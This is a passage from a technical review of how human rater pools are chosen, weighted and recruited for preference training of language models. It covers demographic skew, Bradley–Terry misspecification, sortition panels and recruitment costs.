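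*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with the answers of 60 demographic groups in US opinion surveys. Yang converted each model's scores for the possible answers to a question into probabilities and measured how close these were to each group's answers. The models differed a lot in how well they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups better than others, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

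The models may agree only because they don't favor either answer. Suppose a reward model gives both answers to a yes-or-no question the same score. It then matches a group split 50–50 perfectly and a group split 80–20 less well, so seven such models would all rank the evenly split group first. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) warn about this effect in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* and check their own results against a measure that it does not affect.

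Their findings differ from Yang's. They asked 23 open language models to rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, and compared the models' ratings with those of 971 people. The models matched White and college-educated raters best, and matched men and women almost equally well. The two studies used different kinds of models and different questions, so a developer shouldn't assume that all models lean toward the same groups.

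Occhipinti and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the stage in which a developer turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before tuning, the models were already closer to White raters than to Black raters. Closing the gap would have required moving 36% of the average model's probability by one step on the five-point scale, compared with 19% for the tuned models. Much of the skew therefore comes from the text that models learn from before any rater is involved, so a more representative rater pool could not be expected to remove all of it.

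Preference training can still add its own skew. Li and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Ryan and colleagues, who compared models before and after preference training and found that it affected performance unequally for people in different places. Such a comparison isolates the effect of preference training much better than testing only the finished model. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the raters, because the prompts, candidate responses and instructions also shape the result.

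### Changing who decides

Kirk and colleagues came closest to varying the rater pool. They repeatedly drew a small panel from PRISM's British or American participants, selected the language model that the panel scored highest on average, and measured how much a wider population liked that model. Panels of ten often chose worse models than panels of 100. Panels of only American men tended to choose models that the US sample as a whole liked less than those chosen by representative panels.

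Panels of 100 White Americans chose slightly better models than representative panels of the same size, judged by the average score of the whole US sample. But non-White participants were worse off with those models. A skewed panel can therefore raise the overall average while harming a minority. To detect this harm, developers have to measure the outcome for each group.

The experiment shows that the make-up of a panel can affect a decision, but the panels chose between finished models rather than training one. In training, raters influence thousands of small choices, and the effects of different groups may cancel out or add up. No panel could have satisfied everyone, since even the most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of the Americans who saw it alongside up to three others.

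In a direct test, a developer would give the same comparisons to two pools that differ in one trait, such as religion, and train a separate reward model on each pool's labels. The developer would also split one pool into random halves and train a model on each half. If the models from the two pools differ no more than the models from the two halves, the trait has no detectable effect. None of the studies above includes such a test. There is good evidence that rater pools are skewed and fair evidence that groups disagree on some topics. It is plausible that the skew changes trained models, but this is largely untested.

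### Traits worth recruiting on

Recruiting raters by a trait is worthwhile when the pool is skewed on that trait and people who differ in it are likely to disagree about the comparisons they will label. For a general-purpose assistant, religion is the strongest candidate. It produced some of the clearest differences in what PRISM's participants wanted and the largest gaps in agreement with reward models, though part of those gaps may be due to chance. Asking people how important religion is to them may be more useful than asking their denomination, since a nominal member of a church may want the same responses as an atheist.

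Country of residence comes next, because raters are spread so unevenly across countries and because people in different countries need different facts and follow different customs. But it is a weak substitute for values. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, preferences varied widely within each of the five countries, so a developer that recruited in all five could still miss most people with traditional values if it hired only young graduates in large cities.

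Raters' race and ethnicity matter most for comparisons that involve hate speech, dialect or discrimination, and the relevant groups depend on the country. A developer should also ask raters about their attitudes toward online toxicity before assigning these comparisons. A short questionnaire can cover these attitudes, which seem to predict ratings better than most demographic traits.

General quotas for gender, age and education deserve less effort. The evidence that labels differ by gender is consistently weak, except on specific material such as slurs against women. Age seems to matter mainly in combination with politics or hateful language. Education is worth recording because some pools consist almost entirely of graduates, but there is little evidence that it changes labels. The effect of political orientation is the hardest to judge, since researchers report it for fewer than one task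 in 100. Developers should at least record it when raters are willing to share it.

Prompting a model to answer as a member of a demographic group is not a good substitute for recruiting raters from that group. When Occhipinti and colleagues tried it, the models' ratings moved closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness.

The number of different raters matters as well as their traits. Fleisig and colleagues note that crowdsourcing projects often set no limit on how much one person can contribute. If ten of 100 raters supply half of the labels and the other 90 supply the rest, with the work split equally within each group, the average opinion is only as stable as one from 36 people who contribute equally. Limiting the number of labels per person reduces this problem and requires no information about who the raters are.

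A pilot can show whether a trait matters for a developer's own comparisons. Suppose the aim is to detect a difference of five percentage points in how often two groups choose the more cautious response, and individuals' true rates have a standard deviation of ten points within each group. With 20 comparisons per person, the pilot needs about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 200 comparisons per person, it still needs about 70 people in each group and requires five times as many labels overall.

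## Whose preferences are being estimated

Before a developer can apply a design criterion, someone has to choose a target population, the people whose preferences the data should represent, and an estimand, the quantity to estimate about them. The estimand could be, for example, the share of people who prefer one response to another, or how strongly they prefer it on average. These choices hardly matter if everyone agrees, but if groups disagree, they can determine which response wins.

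Suppose a group makes up 20% of the target population and 80% of its members prefer response X to response Y, while only 45% of everyone else does. Then 52% of the population prefers X. If the group makes up only 4% of the rater pool, 46.4% of the pool prefers X, so a reward model trained on the pool's labels will favour Y. Collecting more labels from the same pool would narrow the uncertainty around 46.4% without moving the estimate towards 52%.

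| Labels | 95% interval for the share who prefer X | Chance that most labels favour X |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37–56% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 43–49% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 45–47% | Practically zero |

The skewed pool biases the estimate by 5.6 points, however many labels the developer buys. After about 80 labels, this bias is larger than the standard error and makes up most of the total error. D-, A- and G-optimality don't capture it because they measure only variance.

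Counting how many people prefer each response also ignores how much the choice matters to each person. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its mostly well-off users. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to give less information about it. This slightly benefits most users but seriously harms poorer students, who rely on that information to work out how to afford college.

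### When the choice of pairs decides the winner

The choice of comparisons can change the estimated preferences even when the rater pool is perfectly representative. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses. One group ranks them X > Y > Z, another Y > Z > X, and the third Z > X > Y. Two thirds of raters then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. In the Bradley–Terry model, a two-to-one split corresponds to a score difference of log 2, or about 0.69.

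| Pairs that receive labels | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XY and YZ | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 | X |
| YZ and ZX | 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 | Y |
| ZX and XY | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 | Z |
| All three equally | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |

With labels on XY and YZ only, the model predicts that 80% of raters prefer X to Z, but two thirds prefer Z. A path design, which compares only neighbours in the expected ranking, would therefore confirm whichever of these three rankings the developer had guessed. Even a small imbalance in the labels also breaks the tie. If XY gets 34% of the labels and the other two pairs get 33% each, then with enough labels the model ranks X first and Y last.

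Updating the design helps in this case. For the scores in the table's first row, the D-optimal design gives 23% of the labels to ZX. With labels in those proportions, the estimated gap between neighbours falls from 0.69 to 0.12, and further updates bring the design close to an equal three-way split of the labels.

None of this would happen if the Bradley–Terry model were correct. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that its estimates would then approach the true scores under a wide range of designs, so the choice of pairs would affect only precision. In the example, the model is misspecified, which Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, define as meaning that no setting of its parameters can reproduce the true pattern. This can happen even when the raters are rational. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and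 colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a population with mixed preferences may not follow a Bradley–Terry model even if each person does.

### Borda counts and the competition

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters disagree, a reward model trained on unlimited labels ranks responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The proof assumes that the developer draws pairs uniformly at random, which is not the case when a selection rule chooses them.

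Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO and to alternatives drawn from any distribution D:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

A response's count therefore depends on how often it is compared with each alternative. In one of their examples, one group gives three responses scores of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average score, 5, and the third has the lowest, 4. DPO ranks the second response above the first when the third makes up 2% of the alternatives, but ranks the first above the second when that share rises to 4%.

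Shirali and colleagues found similar behaviour in real data from a Pew Research Center survey, which asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When the four possible answers were sampled equally, the Borda count's top answer was only the second or third choice among Republicans, among Democrats and among people who leaned toward neither party. A moderate change in the sampling put a different answer first.

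Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad the outcome can get by dividing the highest average utility that any allowed policy could give people by the average utility of the trained policy. For RLHF, this ratio has no upper limit if the choice of one response in a pair can depend on the choice of the other, as it does under any rule that selects pairs. No set of scores fits how raters split on every pair, so the reward model fits the most frequent pairs well and the rare ones badly. If the policy later has to choose between two responses that raters seldom compared, it may choose the worse one. This is a worst-case result and gives little information about typical losses. But Gölz and colleagues are concerned about Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

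A developer can test for the problem. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry scores to some comparisons and checks whether they predict the remaining ones worse than each pair's own win rate does. If the scores predict worse, the ranking only summarizes the comparisons in the data and doesn't reveal a true order, but a path design always passes this test.

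### What statisticians know about selected data

Selection causes similar problems outside preference data. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) notes that many earlier selection algorithms might never find the best available predictor, even with unlimited labels, if none fits the data perfectly.

Tang and colleagues divide the error into three parts. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best approximation that the model allows, and f̂ the fitted model. The average squared error is

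$$\mathbb{E}(\bar f - f^{*})^2 + \mathbb{E}(\hat f - \bar f)^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}(\bar f - f^{*})(\hat f - \bar f),$$

where the averages run over the cases that the model will meet in use. No choice of data can reduce the first part. The second grows if the selected data pull the fit away from f̄. The last part is positive if the two kinds of error point in the same direction and negative if they partly cancel.

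Tang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error, proportional to the largest ratio of a case's frequency in use to its frequency in training. If one kind of comparison makes up 30% of use but 3% of the labels, the largest ratio is at least 10. If it gets no labels, the bound is infinite. Their selection rule therefore rewards representative data and data whose errors are likely to cancel, as well as informative data. In their experiments, it outperformed rules that rewarded information alone.

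*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) instead changes how the experimenter updates beliefs, so that data that contradict the model distort those beliefs less. It uses the same updating rule to choose the design. Both methods limit the harm from a wrong model, but the developer still has to specify which cases matter.

### What raters are for

The right target depends on why the developer is asking people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three accounts of the raters' role. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide, as representatives of the public. The table lists the two kinds of evidence separately because they require different samples.

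| Role of the raters | Whom to sample | If a rater disagrees with the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who choose as the designers would | Correct or remove the rater |
| Provide evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Find out who is right |
| Provide evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Keep the label |
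| Exercise a public's authority | A random and representative panel | Keep the label and act on the result |

Coyne places InstructGPT mainly under extension, partly because OpenAI preferred applicants who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. Anthropic's 2022 data fit the evidence account better because Anthropic mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

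Selecting raters by their rationality parameter β suits extension and factual questions, where raters can be judged against a standard. For the other two roles, it removes the disagreement that the developer wants to record. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch self-defeat, and considers extension and authority incompatible because raters chosen for agreeing with the designers cannot represent anyone else.

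For raters to have authority, the developer must also accept the result. A company that advertises a public panel but overrules it keeps control while appearing to share responsibility.

Coyne recommends collecting data separately for different questions. Designers can decide on a chatbot's tone, people with medical knowledge can check a dosage, and a sample of the community can judge whether a word is offensive. A representative panel should decide whether a chatbot takes a stance on a disputed election. The proposal is sensible but hard to apply to ordinary comparisons, in which one response may be more accurate and the other more polite. Somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts, and Coyne notes that this again raises the question of who has the authority to decide.

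### Reweighting comparisons and raters

A developer who knows each comparison's inclusion probability π, its chance of entering the data, can undo the selection by weighting each label by 1/π. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that this correction is exact when the algorithm itself sets the probabilities. In the cyclic example, suppose XY and YZ each get 45% of the labels and ZX gets 10%. An unweighted fit puts X ahead of Y by 0.37. Weighting each ZX label 4.5 times as much as the others restores the tie.

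The correction fails for any comparison that has no chance of being selected. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, suggest the simple remedy of picking at random some of the time and following the selection rule otherwise. Their weights also account for the pool of candidates shrinking with each choice.

Correcting the selection bias doesn't always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues found that the correction improved linear regression but could be useless or even harmful when training neural networks, where the bias sometimes counteracts overfitting. This supports using corrective weights when fitting a linear score on frozen features, but makes them more doubtful when training the whole network. The case for weights is stronger when measuring a finished model's performance.

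For raters, the usual weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. In the opening example, this gives each member of the underrepresented group a weight of 0.20/0.04 = 5 and everyone else a weight of 0.80/0.96 = 0.83. The weighted estimate is 52% on average, as it should be, but it is less precise. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

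| Group's share of the pool | Weight of its labels | Effective size of 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 4% | 5 | 6,000 |
| 1% | 20 | 2,150 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 250 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat all labels as independent. In a pool of 1,000 raters, a group with a 1% share has ten people, and their personal quirks would determine a fifth of the result. If the pool includes no one from the group, weighting can't correct for their absence.

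Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested this kind of weighting by duplicating labels from an underrepresented group. In their simulated population, half the people were more likely to find tweets offensive, but the skewed rater pool had too few of them. The more the two groups differed, the further the probabilities from models trained on this pool were from the population's views. Duplication reduced the errors to about what training on a representative pool gave, but it did not clearly help for hate speech, which was much rarer. The models' yes-or-no accuracy hardly changed throughout, so a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the skew.

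The simulation assumes that the group's members in the pool have the same preferences as those outside it. This may be false for real raters, since older people who do online piecework may differ from older people in general. Weighting would then correct the demographic mix but still give a wrong estimate of the population's preferences.

### Estimands without the Bradley–Terry assumption

A developer can also choose an estimand that makes sense whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines scores directly from the probability that each item beats each other item. These scores include the Borda count with equal weight on every opponent, and the Bradley–Terry scores closest to the true log-odds when every pair counts equally. In the cyclic example, both give a tie however the labels are divided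 among the pairs, as long as every pair gets some.

To estimate such a score, they predict every win probability with any machine-learning model, then use the labels to correct the predictions. Each correction is the gap between label and prediction, divided by the probability that the pair was chosen for labeling and multiplied by a factor that reflects how much the pair affects the score. This gives valid confidence intervals even if the prediction model is a black box.

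Frauen and colleagues combine their method with optimal design by deriving an A-optimal rule. The rule makes a pair's inclusion probability proportional to the square root of its usefulness divided by its price, with a minimum probability for every pair. In simulations, its average error was 4–15% lower than that of random collection, but the confidence intervals overlapped. They warn that estimates become unstable when some probabilities are very small. The method ranks finished models, so it is still unclear whether it would help train a policy.

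For training, Gölz and colleagues favour Nash learning from human feedback, which does not fit scores to responses. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy within the allowed distance from the reference policy. Because the method uses each pair's win rate, extra labels on a pair make the estimate of that rate more precise without giving the pair more influence. In the cyclic example, with no limit on the distance, the resulting policy gives each response a third of the time.

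Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the average score from anonymous labels. For example, suppose half the raters favour X by a score difference of 10 and the other half favour Y by 3. The average difference is 3.5 in favour of X, but only 52% of labels favour X, the same as if everyone preferred X by 0.09. They also show that a second label from the same person allows an approximate correction, which is a good reason to record who gave each label.

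A developer may also choose not to average raters' preferences. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* fits several reward functions so that the share of them scoring one response above another matches the share of raters who prefer it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* uses the comparisons to estimate which mixtures of opinion the population could have, and builds a policy that reflects those opinions in proportion.

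### Choosing raters by lot

Citizens' assemblies choose members by sortition, a lottery among volunteers that uses quotas to make the group resemble the public. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applies sortition to a pool of 1,394 PRISM raters, who supplied 57,750 comparisons. It sets quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, with a tolerance of 10% of each target. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 members. The lottery makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, which protects people with rare combinations of traits.

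The hard panel is one lottery draw of 145 raters, and training uses only their 5,737 comparisons. The soft panel keeps all the raters but weights each one by π, the chance of being drawn.

Weighting by π looks like a mistake next to the usual 1/π, but here the lottery corrects the skew instead of causing it. Take a pool of 1,000 in which 40 people belong to the underrepresented group, and a panel of 100 that needs 20 of them. Each of the 40 has a 50% chance of selection and everyone else about 8%, a ratio of six to one. That is also the ratio between the weights of 5 and 0.83 above. If L_i is rater i's average training loss and k the size of the panel, then

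$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1k\sum_{i\in\text{panel}} L_i\Big] = \frac1k\sum_i \pi_i L_i,$$

so the soft panel's objective is the average of the hard panel's objective over all possible draws.

Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. They compared a model trained on each of the two panels with the untrained model, one trained on all of PRISM, and one trained on 230 raters from PRISM's own representative US sample. They tested the models against a 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 US adults had written and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, which gave 15,000 rankings.

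The order was the same at every model size: hard panel, US sample, soft panel, all of PRISM, untrained model. The table shows the results for the largest model.

| Comparison | Share of judgments won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hard panel against all of PRISM | 61.8% | 60.2–63.4% |
| Hard panel against US sample | 57.6% | 56.1–59.2% |
| Soft panel against all of PRISM | 52.0% | 50.6–53.4% |

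Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters bring a model closer to the public's values. The soft panel's small lead is consistent with that, but it could also arise because a rater's influence in both panels does not depend on how many comparisons that person supplied. Training on all of PRISM gives more influence to people who supplied more.

The hard panel's larger lead is harder to attribute to demographics. If demographics were the cause, the soft panel should have gained about as much, since it was meant to match the average of all such panels. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, yet the model trained on the panel's data beat the one trained on the US sample in a test of American principles.

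Repetition may explain part of the lead. All models were trained for the same number of steps, or about two passes through all of PRISM, 12 through the US sample's comparisons and 20 through the hard panel's. The order of the results follows the number of passes. Training on the two smaller datasets had changed the models more, so Sana and colleagues retrained those two models with fewer steps until the changes were equal in size. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, but the hard panel's model still made about 12 passes through its comparisons.

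A panel of 145 raters drawn at random from PRISM, without quotas, would have distinguished between these explanations, but none of the five models used one. The study also drew the hard panel only once, so that panel's lead could depend on which raters were selected, and the confidence intervals do not account for this. GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers, so the results reflect one model's interpretation of the constitution.

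By Coyne's standard, the panel gives evidence about a public's views but has no authority of its own. Its members had scored the responses long before the draw, and no developer had agreed to follow their scores.

A later version of the study, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second dataset and calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". The hard panel remains best on PRISM, but the soft panel is more competitive when the quotas would exclude much better data.

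## What it costs to recruit rare perspectives

Weighting can give a small group's raters more influence, but only if the pool contains enough of them. A developer who has too few must pay to find and prepare more raters from the group, then pay for their labels. Finding and preparing each rater is a one-time cost, and for a rare group it can exceed the cost of the labels.

### From a screening question to a label

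The usual way to find members of a group is to ask many people a short question about the trait that defines it. If each screen costs c and a share q of people qualify, one recruit takes 1/q screens on average and costs

$$\frac{c}{q}.$$

If screening one person costs c and a share q of those screened qualify, finding one qualified person costs c/q on average. At $0.50 per screen, that is $25 (50 screens) if 2% qualify and $100 if 0.5% qualify, before any labelling. If only a share r of those who qualify take part, the average cost per recruit rises to c/(qr).

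These prices are realistic. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, researchers must pay participants at least $8 an hour, and the recommended rate is $12. Companies pay Prolific a fee of about 43% on top. At the recommended rate plus the fee, $0.50 buys about 105 seconds of a participant's time. Prolific also lets researchers pay as little as $0.14 for a screen of up to a minute. That is $0.20 with the fee, or $10 per recruit if 2% qualify.

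Researchers can filter Prolific's participants for free by common traits such as age and political affiliation, because Prolific has already asked about them. Prolific also no longer charges extra for samples that match the US or UK population, although it did when Cho (2019) announced them in *Representative Samples Tool is Officially Live!* A competitor, CloudResearch, offers census-matched samples at no extra charge too. The $25 therefore applies mainly to traits that the platform has not recorded, such as a particular experience or an unusual moral view.

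Half an hour of paid training adds $8.57 per recruit at the recommended rate, including the fee. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) recommends that raters pass a test with known answers before they start. If 80% pass, each usable recruit costs ($25 + $8.57)/0.8, or about $42. For preference data, the test should check only whether raters understood the instructions, not whether they agree with the majority.

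The price of a label depends on the rater's skills. The table combines Prolific's general rates with the starting rates in Prolific's *Introducing Domain Experts*, at an assumed 105 seconds per label.

| Rater | Hourly pay | With the company fee | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, minimum pay | $8 | $11.43 | $0.33 |
| General, recommended pay | $12 | $17.14 | $0.50 |
| Language specialist | $30 | $42.86 | $1.25 |
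| Science or programming specialist | $50 | $71.43 | $2.08 |
| Healthcare professional | $100 | $142.86 | $4.17 |

Even these rates may not be enough to recruit raters. One of the 30 dataset builders interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) offered medical experts $75 to $100 an hour to label radiology data and still struggled to hire them. Prices in older papers are a poor guide to current prices because many researchers hired raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026).

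### How many labels to take from each recruit

After spending $25 to find someone, a developer may be tempted to collect hundreds of labels from that person at $0.50 each. But, as with the POPQUORN ratings, labels from one person are not independent. Let ρ be the correlation between two labels from the same rater, and σ² the variance of a single label. If n raters give m labels each, the variance of their average is

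$$\frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. With ρ = 0.1 and 100 labels per person, it is 10.9, so one person's 100 labels give about as much information about the group as one label each from nine people. However many labels one person gives, they are equivalent to at most 1/ρ, or ten, labels from different people.

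To find the best number per person, let C₁ be the cost of recruiting someone and C₂ the cost of a label. A budget B then pays for n = B/(C₁ + mC₂) raters, and the variance becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{B}\,(C_1 + mC_2)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

Multiplied out, this has two terms that depend on m: mC₂ρ, which grows with m, and C₁(1−ρ)/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

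$$m^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{C_1}{C_2}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

For C₁ = $25, C₂ = $0.50 and ρ = 0.1, the best number is √(50 × 9), or about 21. The table shows what $10,000 buys at these prices.

| Labels per person | Raters | Labels | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 392 | 392 | 390 |
| 5 | 363 | 1,815 | 1,300 |
| 21 | 281 | 5,901 | 1,970 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 1,690 |
| 100 | 133 | 13,300 | 1,220 |
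| 500 | 36 | 18,000 | 350 |

On the same budget, a developer who takes 500 labels from each person gets 46 times as many labels as one who takes a single label from each, but learns slightly less about the group. Taking anywhere from 10 to 40 labels per person yields at most about 11% less information than the optimal number.

The best number of labels per recruit falls when recruits are easier to find or their labels cost more. It is about 12 if a free filter finds the group and the only fixed cost is $8.57 of training. It is about 7 for healthcare professionals who cost $25 each to recruit and are paid $4.17 per label. The best number also falls as ρ rises. At the original prices, it is about 49 for ρ = 0.02 and 11 for ρ = 0.3. A developer can estimate ρ from a pilot in which each person labels several comparisons.

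The correlation that matters for a reward model is between a rater's labels on the same feature. Someone who likes religious replies will favor them in every comparison on that theme, but this won't necessarily affect their labels on length or tone. A developer can therefore learn more from each recruit by varying the features being compared.

At the best m, the cost of as much information as one independent label is

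$$\left(\sqrt{C_1\rho} + \sqrt{C_2(1-\rho)}\right)^2.$$

In the example this is $5.07, about ten times the $0.50 that a label costs when the rater needs no screening or training. If the group is four times rarer, C₁ is $100 and the figure rises to $14.70. A developer dividing a budget between groups needs this price rather than the price per label, which would be misleading.

### Ways of finding a small group

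A budget for screening a rare population can be far from the actual cost. Sell, Goldberg and Conron (2015), in *The Utility of an Online Convenience Panel*, used Google's survey app to look for 600 gay or bisexual men, and had to get consent from 8,678 men. That is about 14 men screened per recruit, or $7 if each screen costs $0.50. An estimate based on the official US health survey, in which 2.6% of men identified as gay or bisexual, would have been 38 per recruit, or $19. The app's users were younger and used technology more than average, so the recruits may differ from gay and bisexual men in general.

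Screening becomes very expensive for smaller groups. TransPop, a US study of transgender adults, planned to screen 350,000 people and expected to find 300 to 500 participants, according to UCLA Health's *Williams Institute at UCLA launches first of its kind study*. At $0.50 per screen, the 700 to 1,170 screens needed for each participant would cost $350 to $580. The plan was feasible because Gallup was already interviewing about 1,000 adults a day. Even so, *Sexual orientation in transgender adults in the United States* (Reisner, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports only 274 transgender participants after more than two and a half years.

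Researchers with a list that records the trait can avoid most of this work by oversampling, which means giving members of small groups a higher chance of selection and correcting for it with weights. *Prevalence of dementia in Singapore* drew older adults from a government database and oversampled ethnic minorities. US researchers usually have no such register. *Design and Implementation of the Surveys of Women* combined the postal service's address file with a commercial list of homes likely to include a woman aged 18 to 44, and grouped areas by features such as their share of minority residents. Combining lists improves coverage, but people on two lists have two chances of selection unless researchers remove the duplicates, as this study did.

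Lists can also be wrong about which group a person belongs to. *Survey design and analysis considerations when utilizing misclassified sampling strata* (Mitani, Mercaldo and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey that oversampled racial and ethnic minorities using health records known to be inaccurate. In such a survey, each person's weight should depend on their recorded group, which determined their chance of selection, but the analysis should use the group they report.

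If there is no list at all, researchers can ask members of the group to recruit each other. *Respondent Driven Sampling* describes the method of that name, in which researchers give a few initial participants coupons, usually three each, to pass on to others they know in the group. Researchers pay people both for taking part and for recruiting. A Canadian study, *High heterogeneity of HIV-related sexual risk among transgender people in Ontario, Canada*, reached 433 people from 16 initial participants.

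Referral sampling is cheap per person but imprecise, because people tend to recruit others like themselves. *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* cites simulations on 85 known social networks in which the variance was typically 5 to 10 times that of a simple random sample, and the standard confidence intervals were too narrow. *Our health counts*, a survey of Inuit in Ottawa, assumed a factor of only two when it was planned. At that factor, its original target of 500 adults would give the precision of a simple random sample of 250. At a factor of 5 to 10, it would give the precision of a sample of 50 to 100.

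With a factor of five, referral is worthwhile only if it costs less than a fifth as much per recruit as screening. If screening costs $25 per recruit, referral has to cost under $5, which is hard with two payments per person. If screening costs $350, referral is worthwhile below $70. Referral therefore suits groups that are very rare but well connected.

Existing panels also make recruitment easier, because their operators already know who belongs to the group. KFF, a US health policy organization, and the *Washington Post* found 515 trans adults by pooling three panels and calling back 32 people from earlier surveys. The margin of error was seven percentage points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 200 people, so weighting and combining the sources reduced the effective sample size by more than half.

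Panel price lists also show how much of the cost comes from reaching people. RAND, a US research organization, charges $19,500 for 1,000 adults to answer a five-minute survey and $37,000 for a ten-minute one. For people aged 12 to 21, the prices are $52,000 and $72,000. The extra five minutes cost about the same per person in both groups, $17.50 for adults and $20 for young people. Subtracting that from the five-minute price per person leaves a fixed cost of about $2 per adult and $32 per young person. For 500 responses, the same calculation gives $4 per adult and $24 per young person.

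### Limits that money does not remove

Developers cannot select raters by some traits, whatever their budget. Zhao and colleagues heard that asking raters about parts of their personal lives may be illegal in some countries. Companies that supply raters may also refuse to reveal who the raters are, so a developer can pay for a diverse pool without being able to check that it received one.

Other people are not on the platforms. Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast* lists more than 200,000 active participants in over 40 countries, with the strongest coverage in the US, the UK and Europe, but it offers representative samples only for the US and the UK. Advertising can reach further. Neundorf and Ozturk (2025), in *Recruiting Research Participants*, used Facebook and Instagram adverts to get more than 65,000 completed surveys from 33 countries. The adverts cost about £100 per country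 per day, which is less than £8 per survey even if they ran everywhere for the full five months. Social media adverts still miss people without internet access. A dataset builder in Zhao and colleagues' study noted that reaching them could mean handing out smartphones and hiring local staff.

Recruiting a panel at random, instead of accepting volunteers, helps less than you would expect from its price. Ten minutes of an adult's time costs $37 on RAND's randomly recruited panel and about $2.86 on Prolific, which uses volunteers. In a 2016 Pew Research Center comparison reported by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, Pew's own randomly recruited panel had an average estimated bias of 7.8 percentage points across 20 benchmarks, and the six volunteer samples they list had between 5.8 and 8.1.

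False claims of eligibility distort the results most when a group is small. Suppose 10,000 people answer a screening question, 2% truly qualify, and 2% of the others say they do, whether by mistake or to get the work. The developer recruits 200 genuine members and 196 people who don't qualify. If 80% of genuine members and 45% of the others support response X, as in the earlier example, average support among the recruits will be 63%. If the group made up 30% of the population, the same rate of false claims would add only 140 ineligible people to 3,000 genuine members. Prolific advises researchers to hide the qualifying question among several others, so that people can't guess which answer leads to paid work.

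Excluding raters whose demographic answers change catches some impostors, but it also removes honest people. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, recruited raters through Prolific by age and ethnicity, then asked about both again. Many people who had registered as Latino or Hispanic now described themselves as White, but people can identify as both, so these answers were not necessarily errors. The researchers excluded raters who gave mismatched answers or failed attention checks, and recruited replacements. In the end, 744 of 929 raters remained in the analysis, which raised the cost per usable rater by about a quarter if everyone received the same pay.

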